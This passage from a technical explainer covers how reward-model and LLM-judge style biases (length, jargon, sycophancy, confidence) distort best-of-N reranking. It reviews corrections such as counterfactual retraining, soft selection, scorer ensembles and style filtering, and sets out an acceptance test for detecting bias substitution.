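Retraining can change what a scorer prefers, provided that the new pairs show the right preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with preference pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted style. They had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add the style, and kept the winning answer unchanged. They then fine-tuned their reward models on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the data varied.

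The average miscalibration rate, which measures disagreement with people, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between the models' skew rate and the human skew rate fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

The averages combine improvements for three styles with worse results for two. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The models had originally chosen structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often. The answer with the added style always lost in the new pairs, so they pushed the models further from both structured and sycophantic answers. A builder should therefore create such pairs only for styles that the scorer overvalues.

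Zhou and colleagues trained both reward models and an LLM judge in a similar way. For each existing pair, GPT-4o wrote further losing answers that contained subtle errors but displayed an irrelevant feature, such as attractive formatting. GPT-4o then checked that the original winner was still better, which removed 11.9% of the new material. The reward models learned to score the winner above all the losers at once, by minimising:

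loss = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / ( e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s⁻/τ) + Σ e^(s̃ᵢ/τ) ) )

Here s⁺ is the winner's score, s⁻ is the original loser's, and the s̃ᵢ are the scores of the added losers. The constant τ, set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss changes with score gaps. With a single loser and τ = 1, this is ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

The LLM judge first learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples of each bias. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct verdicts. Both stages ran on eight A100 GPUs.

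| Scorer and training | Bias sensitivity rate | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model, ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B reward model, with added losers | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model, with added losers | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge, untrained | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
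| Qwen2.5-7B judge, with added losers | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

The data mattered more than the new loss. When the Qwen reward model was trained on the added losing answers with an ordinary pairwise loss, its bias sensitivity rate still fell to 14.4%. However, the reward models' accuracy fell slightly on the original pairs, and by 2.6 and 4.0 points on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

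The last column suggests that this training overshot too. In most of the altered pairs, the irrelevant feature was added to the worse answer and removed from the better one. A scorer that ignored the feature should be about equally accurate on the original and altered pairs, but all three retrained scorers were 5 to 7 points more accurate on the altered ones. Rewriting may have made some of the worse answers easier to spot. More likely, the scorers learned to treat the features as signs of a bad answer, because the added answers that had them always lost.

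For theory, a builder could avoid this by letting users choose the winner of each constructed pair. The theoretical version would then win 30% of the advice pairs and 60% of the explanation pairs. Unlike a single subtraction, a reward model trained on these pairs could learn both preferences, if it can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues labelled their training pairs this way.

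## Changing how the winner is selected

A builder who can't correct the scorer, or doesn't trust the correction, can instead change how the system uses the scores. The simplest changes make selection less strict, which weakens all of its effects, including the useful ones. Reducing a style bias while keeping the gain in quality requires information that the scores don't contain, such as which style the user wants.

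### Selecting less strictly

Using fewer candidates is the easiest change. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, going from 16 candidates to 4 removes 42% of the style shift, but also 42% of the quality gain. It also saves three quarters of the computation.

In this model, no rule that uses only the scores can reduce the effect on theory share without reducing the effect on average quality in proportion, because both depend on how high the selected answers score. Less strict selection has an advantage only where quality falls at the very top of the ranking. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-N got worse beyond 16 candidates. The preference labels had 25% noise, about the level of disagreement among real annotators.

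Soft best-of-N keeps all the candidates but picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores:

P(candidate i is returned) = e^(β·rᵢ) / Σ e^(β·rⱼ), summed over all N candidates

Here rᵢ is the candidate's score, and β sets how strict the selection is. At β = 0 every candidate has the same chance, and as β grows the rule approaches plain best-of-N. Suppose the pool for the late colleague contains two lectures and two scripts:

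| β | Lecture, score 2.0 | Script, score 1.8 | Lecture, score 1.2 | Script, score 0.5 | Either lecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 33% | 18% | 9% | 58% |
| 5 | 72% | 27% | 1% | under 0.1% | 73% |
| No limit (plain best-of-N) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At β = 1, the odds between the first lecture and the better script match the Bradley-Terry formula, so a lead of 0.2 points no longer guarantees selection. However, the user gets the lowest-scoring answer 9% of the time.

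Mayrink Verdun and colleagues introduced the method in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). They proved that, as the pool grows, the output approaches a fixed distribution, in which each answer's probability under the base model is multiplied by e^(β·r) and rescaled. The divergence from this distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This limits the style shift. If scores are normal and β is 1 per standard deviation, the average score rises by at most one standard deviation, however many candidates there are. With a correlation of 0.3, theory share then rises by at most 0.3 standard deviations, whereas under plain best-of-N it would keep rising.

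Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, tested soft best-of-N with a strong and a weak reward model. A small language model answered prompts from a safety dataset, and an LLM judge rated how harmless the selected answers were. With the weak reward model, plain best-of-N got worse in large pools, and soft best-of-N declined less. The effect was small, since all the ratings lay between roughly 0.48 and 0.52. With the strong reward model they ranged from about 0.50 to 0.85, so using a better reward model mattered far more than softening the selection rule.

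Aminian and colleagues also derive conditions under which soft selection has a smaller upper limit on lost quality than always picking the highest-scoring answer. These limits describe the worst case, so soft selection isn't guaranteed to do better with a given scorer. The right β also depends on the scale of the scores. In these tests, each score was first converted to its rank among 256 answers to the same prompt, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and β went up to 256.

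### When plain best-of-N is hard to beat

Earlier theory measured the average true quality of the selected answers and found plain best-of-N suboptimal. Sriraman and Block (*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Conference on Learning Theory, 2026) reach a more favourable conclusion using the win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats a random answer from the base model.

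Their measure of the scorer's error, ε, is the share of pairs of ordinary answers that the scorer puts in the wrong order, with a tie on only one side counting as half. They compare best-of-N with any target system the builder might want to match, and prove that, up to a constant factor:

loss in win rate ≤ N × ε × log(1/ε) + coverage gap

The coverage gap is the part of the target's output that would still be missing if the base model produced every answer M times as often, where M = N / log(1/ε). More candidates shrink this gap but give the scorer's errors more influence, so N has to be tuned. Sriraman and Block also prove that plain best-of-N, when well tuned, is close to optimal in the sense that any rule limited to sampling and scoring answers must, in some cases, lose nearly as much.

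The result depends on several assumptions:

- The candidates are independent samples from the base model.
- The answers to a prompt have one true ranking.
- The scorer makes few errors on pairs of ordinary answers.
- The builder has found the right N.
- Winning is what counts, however large or small the difference in quality.

The second assumption is doubtful for advice, since in the earlier example 30% of users preferred the theoretical version and 70% the practical one. The third is hard to meet. With eight candidates and an error of 1%, the first term is 0.37. With an error of 10% it is 1.84, which sets no limit because a win rate can't fall by more than 1. Even the two reward models with equal accuracy in Zhou and colleagues' comparison chose the worse answer in 17% of the unaltered pairs.

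The theorem also doesn't rule out better rules that use more than the scores. Style bias is one of the errors that ε counts, and the scores alone can't show which answers scored high because of it. A rule can identify those answers by using a label for each answer's style together with information about what the user wants.

To let builders use large pools without tuning N, Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random among the best N/M candidates. With 64 candidates and M = 8, the system returns one of the top eight. The limit on the loss becomes M × ε, plus the coverage gap at M, plus 1/N, so adding candidates no longer increases the effect of the scorer's errors. But builders then have to tune M, and Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual choice where a builder can limit the pool.

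This rule caps the style shift but doesn't remove it. If scores are normally distributed, the top eighth of a very large pool averages 1.65 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.42 for ordinary best-of-8 and 3.24 for best-of-1,000.

### Penalising unusual answers

Regularized best-of-N subtracts a penalty from the score of any candidate that differs from what the language model typically writes. The idea is that a scorer is least reliable on answers unlike those it has seen. Ichihara and colleagues compare several versions, each with its own strength β:

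- Distance: r(x, y) − β × (average cosine distance from y to the sampled answers)
- Probability: r(x, y) + β × log(probability of y under the language model)
- Length: r(x, y) − β / (number of tokens in y)

The distance version in effect adds consensus selection to the score, so it also favors the majority style. In the earlier pool of three lectures and two scripts, similarity is 0.9 within a style and 0.6 between styles. The average distance, including each answer's zero distance to itself, is therefore 0.20 for a lecture and 0.26 for a script. The penalty gives lectures an advantage of only 0.03 points at β = 0.5, but 1.2 points at β = 20. The best β in the experiments ranged from 0.0001 to 20, depending on the scorer and the prompts, so the effect on style could be anything from negligible to decisive.

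The length version penalises short answers. At β = 20, a 50-token answer loses 0.4 points and a 200-token answer loses 0.1. Ichihara and colleagues devised it after finding that the probability version favoured short answers, since an answer's length and its probability were negatively correlated (−0.85 to −0.92).

They sampled 128 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, on 805 prompts from the AlpacaFarm dataset and 1,000 each on harmlessness and helpfulness from HH-RLHF. Five reward models served as scorers, and a sixth decided whether each method's answer beat that of plain best-of-N. The table summarises the win rates over all 15 combinations of scorer and dataset, with ties counted as half a win:

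| Method | Average win rate against plain best-of-N | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | 51.8% | 49.0–62.2% |
| Length penalty | 51.3% | 49.9–54.8% |
| Probability penalty | 40.7% | 13.9–50.0% |
| Consensus selection alone | 35.9% | 6.1–57.4% |
| Random answer | 23.8% | 0.8–52.7% |

The distance penalty's best result, a 62.2% win rate, came with a scorer that barely agreed with the sixth model, which served as the judge. On the harmlessness prompts, the two models' rankings had a correlation of only 0.09, and a random answer beat the scorer's choice 52.7% of the time. With the scorer that agreed best with the sixth model, the distance penalty won 49.9% of the time on all three datasets. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can lower quality when the scorer is good.

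The length penalty did slightly better than plain best-of-N in 12 of the 15 combinations and was less sensitive to β. But the comparison was based on scores from a reward model, which may favour longer answers. If a builder's scorer already overvalues length, this penalty would make the bias worse.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) builds caution about unusual answers into the reward estimates, again without changing the reward model. But this caution is of limited use against an ordinary style bias. If 40% of candidates are lectures, a lecture isn't unusual, and the scorer may still overrate it.

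### Combining several scorers

Another remedy is to use several scorers together, and the most direct human evaluation of it comes from translation research. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used automatic quality metrics such as COMET and MetricX to select from 128 sampled translations. They compared the selected translations with those from greedy decoding, in which the language model writes one translation by always taking the most probable next word.

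Selecting translations with a single metric also raised their scores on related metrics, but human raters found no gain over greedy decoding. A builder who selects answers with one reward model and evaluates them with a similar one can likewise mistake higher scores for better answers. When Kovacs and colleagues instead averaged the candidates' ranks across several metrics, human ratings improved significantly.

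This 2024 result is about an older language model, and translation leaves less room for style than advice does. The raters judged quality, so the test doesn't show whether the ensemble changed the style of the translations. More recent work on combining scorers has relied on automatic measures of quality. For example, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested ensembles drawn from five models in three families, using a separate Llama-family model as a proxy for true quality.

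Averaging ranks prevents the scorer with the widest scale from deciding everything. In this example, only scorer A favours the lecture:

| Candidate | Scorer A | Scorer B | Scorer C | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Script | 6.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Mixed answer | 5.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

The lecture wins on average score because A's scores are so large, while the script wins on average rank. However, averaging ranks ignores how large each lead is, so a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one.

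Averaging several scorers does not help if they all favour answers that lecture the reader. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein et al. (2023) tested ensembles of reward models in both training and reranking. The ensembles did better than single models, particularly when their members had been pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But the ensembles kept some faults because every member made similar errors.

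Afrin and Shihab give the arithmetic for scorers whose errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of c:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + c × (J − 1)/J), where J is the number of scorers

If the correlation between scorers is 0.5, five of them reduce the variance only as much as 1.7 independent scorers would, and no number of them can reduce it more than two independent scorers would.

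Combining scorers can also increase a style shift. Suppose quality accounts for 30% of the variance in each scorer's ratings, a shared preference for theory accounts for 10%, and independent noise accounts for 60%. Averaging four such scorers removes three quarters of the noise variance but none of the shared preference. With eight candidates, the gain in quality rises from 0.78 to 1.05 standard deviations, and the shift towards theory rises from 0.45 to 0.61.

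Agreement between the scorers wouldn't reveal the problem either. If three scorers each add 0.5 to every lecture, they disagree exactly as much as they would without the bonus. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by moving an arbitrary amount from the shared error into the assumed true quality. All the scores stay the same, so they can't show which split between error and quality is correct.

Finding a bias that all the scorers share therefore requires outside evidence, such as users' choices between counterfactual pairs. A single stronger judge is a weaker check because, when it disagrees with all the scorers, the error could be its own or one they share. Two judges solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the scorers' errors, but two similar language models are unlikely to meet that condition.

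A builder can use the measured biases to choose which reward models to combine. Reward models that favour long answers can offset ones that favour short answers, as long as the biases are similar in size on the builder's own prompts. In theory, several reward models trained on the same preference data would probably be a poor choice.

### Choosing the style first

The system can choose a style before comparing any scores, then rank only the candidates in that style. Because these candidates all have the same style, the scorer's style preference can't affect which one wins. If the user with the late colleague wants something to do, the reranker drops the lectures and returns the highest-scoring script. It makes no difference whether the scorer gives lectures a bonus of 0.5 or 5 points, so the builder doesn't need to know the size of the bonus. The method also works with closed scorers.

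Choosing only among qualifying candidates shrinks the pool, which lowers the winner's expected score. If four of eight candidates qualify, the expected maximum falls from 1.42 to 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If each candidate instead has a 50% chance of qualifying, the number that qualify varies, and the average falls slightly further, to 0.97. Sampling 16 candidates instead of eight would recover most of the loss but take twice the computation.

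Quality may well fall less than the score does. Some of the lectures the system drops scored highly only because of the bonus, so the user loses nothing without them.

A rare style is a bigger problem. If only 10% of candidates are scripts, 43% of eight-candidate pools contain none, and the system has to sample more or return an answer in the wrong style. Sampling until one script appears takes ten candidates on average, and the scorer then has no other script to compare it with.

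The system also needs a way to choose the style. Some users state their preference, for example by asking for steps. Otherwise the system can classify the prompt as a request for advice or for an explanation and use the style that most users prefer for that type. If 70% of people asking for advice prefer the practical version, always choosing it matches the preference of 70% of them, while choosing each style in proportion to its popularity would match only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). A setting or a follow-up question serves a mixed group of users better.

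Under this rule, a student who wants the theories of motivation for an essay would never get them if the prompt were misclassified, whereas an ordinary reranker would return them some of the time. When the classification is uncertain, the system can rank all the candidates together.

Some of the bias remains after filtering because the labeller makes errors. With the labeller from the earlier example and a pool that is 40% theoretical, about 7% of the candidates labelled practical are really theoretical. With their bonus of 0.5 and Gumbel noise, these candidates win on about 11% of prompts in large pools, compared with 52% for theoretical candidates without the filter.

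The scorer also keeps its preferences within the chosen style. Among practical scripts, which can be up to one third theory, it may still pick the one with the most theory or the most jargon. Filtering on several attributes at once would solve this in principle, but each added filter shrinks the pool. If half of the candidates pass each of three independent filters, only one in eight passes all three.

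### Asking for the style

The builder can also instruct the language model, for example, to give steps the user can take this week and to keep explanations brief. If this raises the share of practical candidates from 60% to 95%, the scorer has few lectures to choose from. With the same bonus of 0.5 and Gumbel noise, lectures would win at most 8% of the time.

Asking the model not to lecture leaves nearly the whole pool usable, unlike filtering alone. If the system also drops the remaining lectures, the expected maximum score is about 1.39 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.97 when half the candidates qualify. Without the filter, the system needs no labels while it is running.

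However, an instruction can change more than the style. A model told to be practical may leave out a warning or an explanation that the user needs, or give steps when it should first ask a question. Filtering chooses among the candidates without changing them. An instruction also works only if the language model follows it, and a new version may follow it differently.

If the scorer is given the instruction, it may reward answers that comply, which helps when the user wants steps. If it is given only the user's prompt, it scores the scripts as before. The builder should try both on the same logged prompts and compare the winners' quality as well as their style.

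For most rerankers, a sensible first choice is to prompt the model for the style the user wants and then filter out candidates that don't follow it, provided the system can identify that style. When it can't, combining scorers with different biases is more promising than selecting less strictly, though it takes more compute. All the remedies below work with a closed scorer.

| Remedy | Main cost | What the builder needs | Bias it addresses |
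|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller N | Less gain in quality, but less computation | Scores | Any, in proportion to the quality given up |
| Soft best-of-N, or a random choice among the top candidates | Some loss of quality when the scorer is good | Scores and prompts for tuning | Overrating of answers at the very top |
| Distance penalty | One embedding per candidate | Scores, texts and prompts for tuning | Preference for unusual answers, but it favours the majority style |
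| Length penalty of Ichihara and colleagues | Almost none | Scores, lengths and prompts for tuning | Preference for short answers |
| Averaging ranks | One scoring run per scorer | Several different scorers | Biases that the scorers don't share |
| Choosing the style first | Labels and a smaller pool | Scores, labels and the wanted style | Any preference between the labelled styles |
| Asking for the style | Possible side effects on content | Control of the prompt and the wanted style | Preference between styles, as far as the model complies |

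## Checking that the bias was removed and not moved

Subtracting a scorer's preference for theory leaves its other preferences in place, and they may then have more influence on which answer wins. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, where a correction makes the scorer rely less on one attribute but makes selection depend more on another.

Suppose a scorer favours both theory and a confident tone, neither of which makes an answer better:

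score = 0.3 × theory + 0.3 × confidence + everything else

Both attributes and the total score have a standard deviation of 1 among candidates for the same prompt, and "everything else" is unrelated to either attribute. Practical answers tend to sound more confident, so theory and confidence have a within-prompt correlation of −0.5 and the two preferences partly cancel. The builder then subtracts the theory term. With normally distributed scores and eight candidates, this happens:

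| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of score with theory | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Correlation of score with confidence | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Shift in theory, in standard deviations | +0.21 | −0.21 |
| Shift in confidence, in standard deviations | +0.21 | +0.43 |

The selected answers shift twice as far towards confidence as before, although the scorer gives confidence the same weight. They also shift away from theory, although the score no longer includes it, because the confident answers now being selected tend to be practical.

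### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by what happens to the answers that the system produces with it. They ask whether true quality rises or falls, and whether any irrelevant attribute other than the target drifts:

| | No other irrelevant attribute drifts | Another irrelevant attribute drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Success | Success with side effects |
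| Quality stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

When a correction improves the answers but also introduces a new style bias, the improvement makes the bias easy to miss. The builder then starts the next round of corrections without knowing the bias is there.

Overcorrection happens either because the correction is too strong or because the attribute carried information about quality. To find out which, a builder can rerun selection with a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction. If quality at any of these strengths is higher than with no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none of them improves quality, the attribute was probably informative, and a weaker correction won't solve the problem.

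The outcome can also depend on the answers used to fit the correction. In one of the paper's simulations, changing only the average level of the target attribute in those answers changed the outcome from success with side effects to harmful substitution.

### What a fixed test set cannot show

Most tests of a correction score a fixed set of answers, such as the pairs in RewardBench. If the builder also fitted the correction on that set, it is almost certain to pass the test for the target attribute. The weights on other attributes may also look unchanged, as the weight on confidence did in the example.

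Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish between success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

The proof constructs an example in which the score is the sum of two irrelevant attributes and quality. Call the irrelevant attributes theory and confidence. The correction subtracts theory, and all three quantities are uncorrelated in the fixed set. Four language models differ only in how theory relates to the other two in their answers:

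| Correlation of theory with confidence | Correlation of theory with quality | Confidence after the correction | Quality after the correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Unchanged | Rises | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Falls | Rises | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | Slightly positive | Falls | Falls | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | Unchanged | Falls | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same fixed set, scorer and correction, so they have the same fixed-set scores. But the correction stops reranking from favouring theory, and so also from favouring whatever accompanies theory in a particular model's answers.

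This proof covers training with a penalty for moving away from the base model, and the distribution that soft best-of-N approaches in large pools. Plain best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so some of the four models would give different outcomes, but the problem remains. With eight candidates, the correction raises the winner's average quality from 0.50 to 1.01 standard deviations for the model in the first row and lowers it from 1.07 to 1.01 for the model in the last row. For the last model, the shift towards confidence also grows from 0.71 to 1.01, so the outcome is substitution.

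A companion theorem shows that comparing the system's outputs before and after the correction is enough to identify the outcome. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in those outputs. Meeting the theorem's conditions is harder, since the builder needs to know true quality and which attributes are irrelevant.

This check is easier for people who build rerankers than for people who train language models. They can log whole pools of candidate answers, run the old and new scorers on the same pools, and see exactly which answers change, without training anything.

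Fixed-set scores are still useful for choosing a scorer. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models generally gave better results, and that the link was closer for best-of-N than for training. Lamparth and colleagues cite rank correlations from that work of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for training. Reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes its scores as a strong signal for best-of-N but insufficient for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when a system's own prompts or outputs differ substantially from the benchmark's.

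### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two length corrections. Huang and colleagues' regression subtracts the trend of score against length, and Fein and colleagues' method removes a length direction from the activations. A small Llama model wrote 64 candidates for each prompt, and five reward models chose among them with and without each correction. The prompts were 512 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 807 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, none of which had been used to fit the corrections.

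On AlpacaEval, the regression looked like a success by the usual measure. The correlation between score and length across all answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037, averaged over the five models in absolute value. Within prompts, the results were different. The win rates in this table come from comparing the answers selected with and without the correction, adjusted for length:

| Reward model, on AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | Direction removed | Regression | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, regression |
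|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

With the regression, all four newer reward models favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. If scores are normally distributed, the smallest Skywork model went from selecting answers about 0.2 standard deviations longer than average to selecting answers about 0.5 standard deviations shorter. Every win rate except the 50.1% differs significantly from 50%.

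On the mathematics problems, the regression pushed the reward models the other way:

| Reward model, on GSM8K | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | Direction removed | Regression | Accuracy, uncorrected | Direction removed | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.297 | −0.005 | 0.015 | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.146 | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% |
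| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.022 | −0.007 | 0.112 | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | −0.008 | 0.134 | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | −0.013 | 0.074 | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% |

The newer models had almost no length preference on these problems, and the regression introduced a preference for long answers. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 3.6 points, or about 29 problems.

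Differences between prompts probably explain both results. On AlpacaEval, the trend across all answers was steeper than the trend within prompts, so subtracting it overcorrected. On GSM8K, hard problems may get long answers and low scores. The regression would then estimate a length penalty and compensate for it, even though there was no such penalty within prompts. The re-test didn't include the version that first subtracts each prompt's averages.

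Removing the direction worked better overall, but the AllenAI model's selected answers won only 46.2% of comparisons, even though its length correlation moved almost to zero. Judged by length correlation alone, the correction would have looked successful. Nobody measured other attributes in this test, so the low win rate could reflect either overcorrection or substitution. In a separate check by Fein and colleagues on data unlike that used for fitting, their length correction raised the same model's overall length correlation from 0.369 to 0.441.

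The re-test doesn't settle which correction is better. Lamparth and Fein helped develop the one that did better, and they ran the regression at a single strength without tuning it for each reward model. The regression's win rates are all within two points of 50%, and the length-adjusted win rate still depends somewhat on length. The evidence that a correction can pass on the target and fail on selected answers is stronger than the evidence for ranking the two methods.

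### A length penalty in training

The paper's clearest case of substitution comes from training a language model, not from reranking. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning on scores from a Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in the answer and repeated each setting four times.

| | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
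|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither change. A builder who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have accepted the penalty.

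It is less certain that accuracy fell because the pressure moved to confidence. Confidence rose only four points while accuracy fell 15, and the penalty may have damaged the answers in some other way. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers drove the change. The four runs with the strongest penalty also varied widely, with a 95% interval for trivia accuracy of 29% to 52%.

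A reranker would probably show a smaller effect than training, because training can make a model write kinds of answers it almost never wrote before, while best-of-N can only choose among the sampled candidates.

### How common the problem is

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting preference-trained models and found none with enough evidence to show that it worked without side effects. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including the two in the re-test. Twelve others improved the output, but their evaluations didn't cover enough other attributes. The remaining 13 had no usable measure of how the correction itself changed output quality.

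The methods didn't necessarily fail, because most of their developers didn't measure what this standard requires. Some of the classifications are also debatable. For one of the five, the original researchers described the fall in quality as not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

The same gap exists in newer work. He et al. retrained three reward models to resist biases that their explanations had revealed. These models improved more on two bias benchmarks than models given the same amount of ordinary preference data, and they largely kept their general accuracy, but all of these scores come from fixed test sets. BiasReducer's developers did check verbosity, sycophancy and quality in selected answers, which is closer to what a builder needs, though BiasReducer was designed to correct verbosity and sycophancy, among other attributes.

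### Which attributes to track

When a correction targets theory, the minimum list to check is length, confidence, sycophancy and jargon. Lamparth and colleagues recommend the first three for any correction, and jargon is included because it often accompanies theory. Lists and bold text are worth adding because they are easy to count. The share of an answer's words that also appear in the question is also worth adding, and is one of the measures in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*.

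Sycophancy can vary with length, so a correction that favours short answers could select more flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than other answers, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. This is only a correlation, and it disappeared when the researchers used the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts to measure sycophancy.

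No list of attributes to check can be complete. *UNMASK* (2026) searched parts of RewardBench 2 for surface features that separate better answers from worse ones. In the part about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate features was significant. This result doesn't show whether the answers contained no such signal or the features couldn't express it. A builder can therefore claim at most that the bias didn't move to another attribute on the list. An automated search for biases can suggest more attributes, and reading fifty or so prompts where the correction changed the winner may reveal others.

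### An acceptance test

A builder who wants to correct a bias towards theory can test the correction as follows:

1. Write down the attributes, the pool size and the pass thresholds before looking at any results.
2. Sample pools for new prompts that played no part in fitting the correction. Include some prompts in which the user states a wrong belief, since sycophancy rarely shows up otherwise.
3. Run the old and new scorers on the same pools. For each attribute, subtract its value in the old winner from its value in the new winner, and average the differences separately for each type of prompt.
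4. Where the winners differ, ask people which they prefer, without telling them which scorer chose it. An LLM judge can replace some of them if it comes from a different model family and learned from different preference data than the scorer.
5. Repeat the test with candidates from a second language model of a different family.

Running both scorers on the same pools of candidate answers saves people a lot of rating. If both scorers pick the same answer on 600 of 1,000 prompts, people only have to judge the other 400. A correction that changes the prompt instructions needs new pools because it changes the candidates.

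Checking on a second language model matters because the relationships between attributes differ between models, and the outcome in the proof depends on those relationships. A builder who never changes models could skip this step, but most change models often enough to need it.

The thresholds should be fixed amounts, such as five percentage points, and the whole 95% interval for the change should lie inside them. By default, Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as zero if it lies within the test's margin of error. A small test has a wide margin, so drift is easy to miss. With fixed thresholds, a correction checked on a small test fails because the interval is too wide. Requiring every attribute to pass makes it harder to accept a good correction without making it easier to accept a bad one.

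The target also needs a threshold other than a style shift of zero. In the earlier example, 30% of users who wanted advice preferred the theoretical version. If 25% of candidates are theoretical, a scorer that matched those users' preferences would return a theoretical answer on about 13% of prompts, assuming eight candidates and Gumbel noise. A reasonable range is therefore 9% to 17%.

Here is a hypothetical result for 1,000 advice prompts. The sycophancy row uses another 400 prompts that contain a wrong belief. Both language models write theoretical answers 25% of the time.

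| Measure | Pass if the 95% interval is | First language model | Second language model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical winners (the target) | Within 9–17% | 43% before, 14 ± 2% after | 43% before, 13 ± 2% after | Pass |
| Change in length | Within 20 words of zero | −6 ± 8 words | −9 ± 8 words | Pass |
| Change in winners with jargon | Within 5 points of zero | −2 ± 2 points | −1 ± 2 points | Pass |
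| Change in winners that agree with a wrong belief | Within 5 points of zero | +1 ± 3 points | 0 ± 3 points | Pass |
| Change in winners that promise success without qualification | Within 5 points of zero | +12 ± 3 points | +15 ± 3 points | **Fail** |
| People who prefer the new winner, where the winners differ | Above 50% | 49 ± 5% | 43 ± 5% | **Fail** |

The correction has its intended effect, and most of the other attributes barely change. But with both language models, it substitutes one bias for another. The user whose colleague misses deadlines may now get a script that promises the colleague will never miss another one, instead of a more careful script that also says what to do if the talk fails. People see no clear improvement in the first model's answers, perhaps because the benefit of practical advice and the harm of false promises cancel out. The second model's answers get worse.

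The builder can try weaker versions of the correction on the same pools, or estimate the bias towards confidence and correct that too. The final version then needs another full test on new prompts, because the builder used the current ones to choose it.
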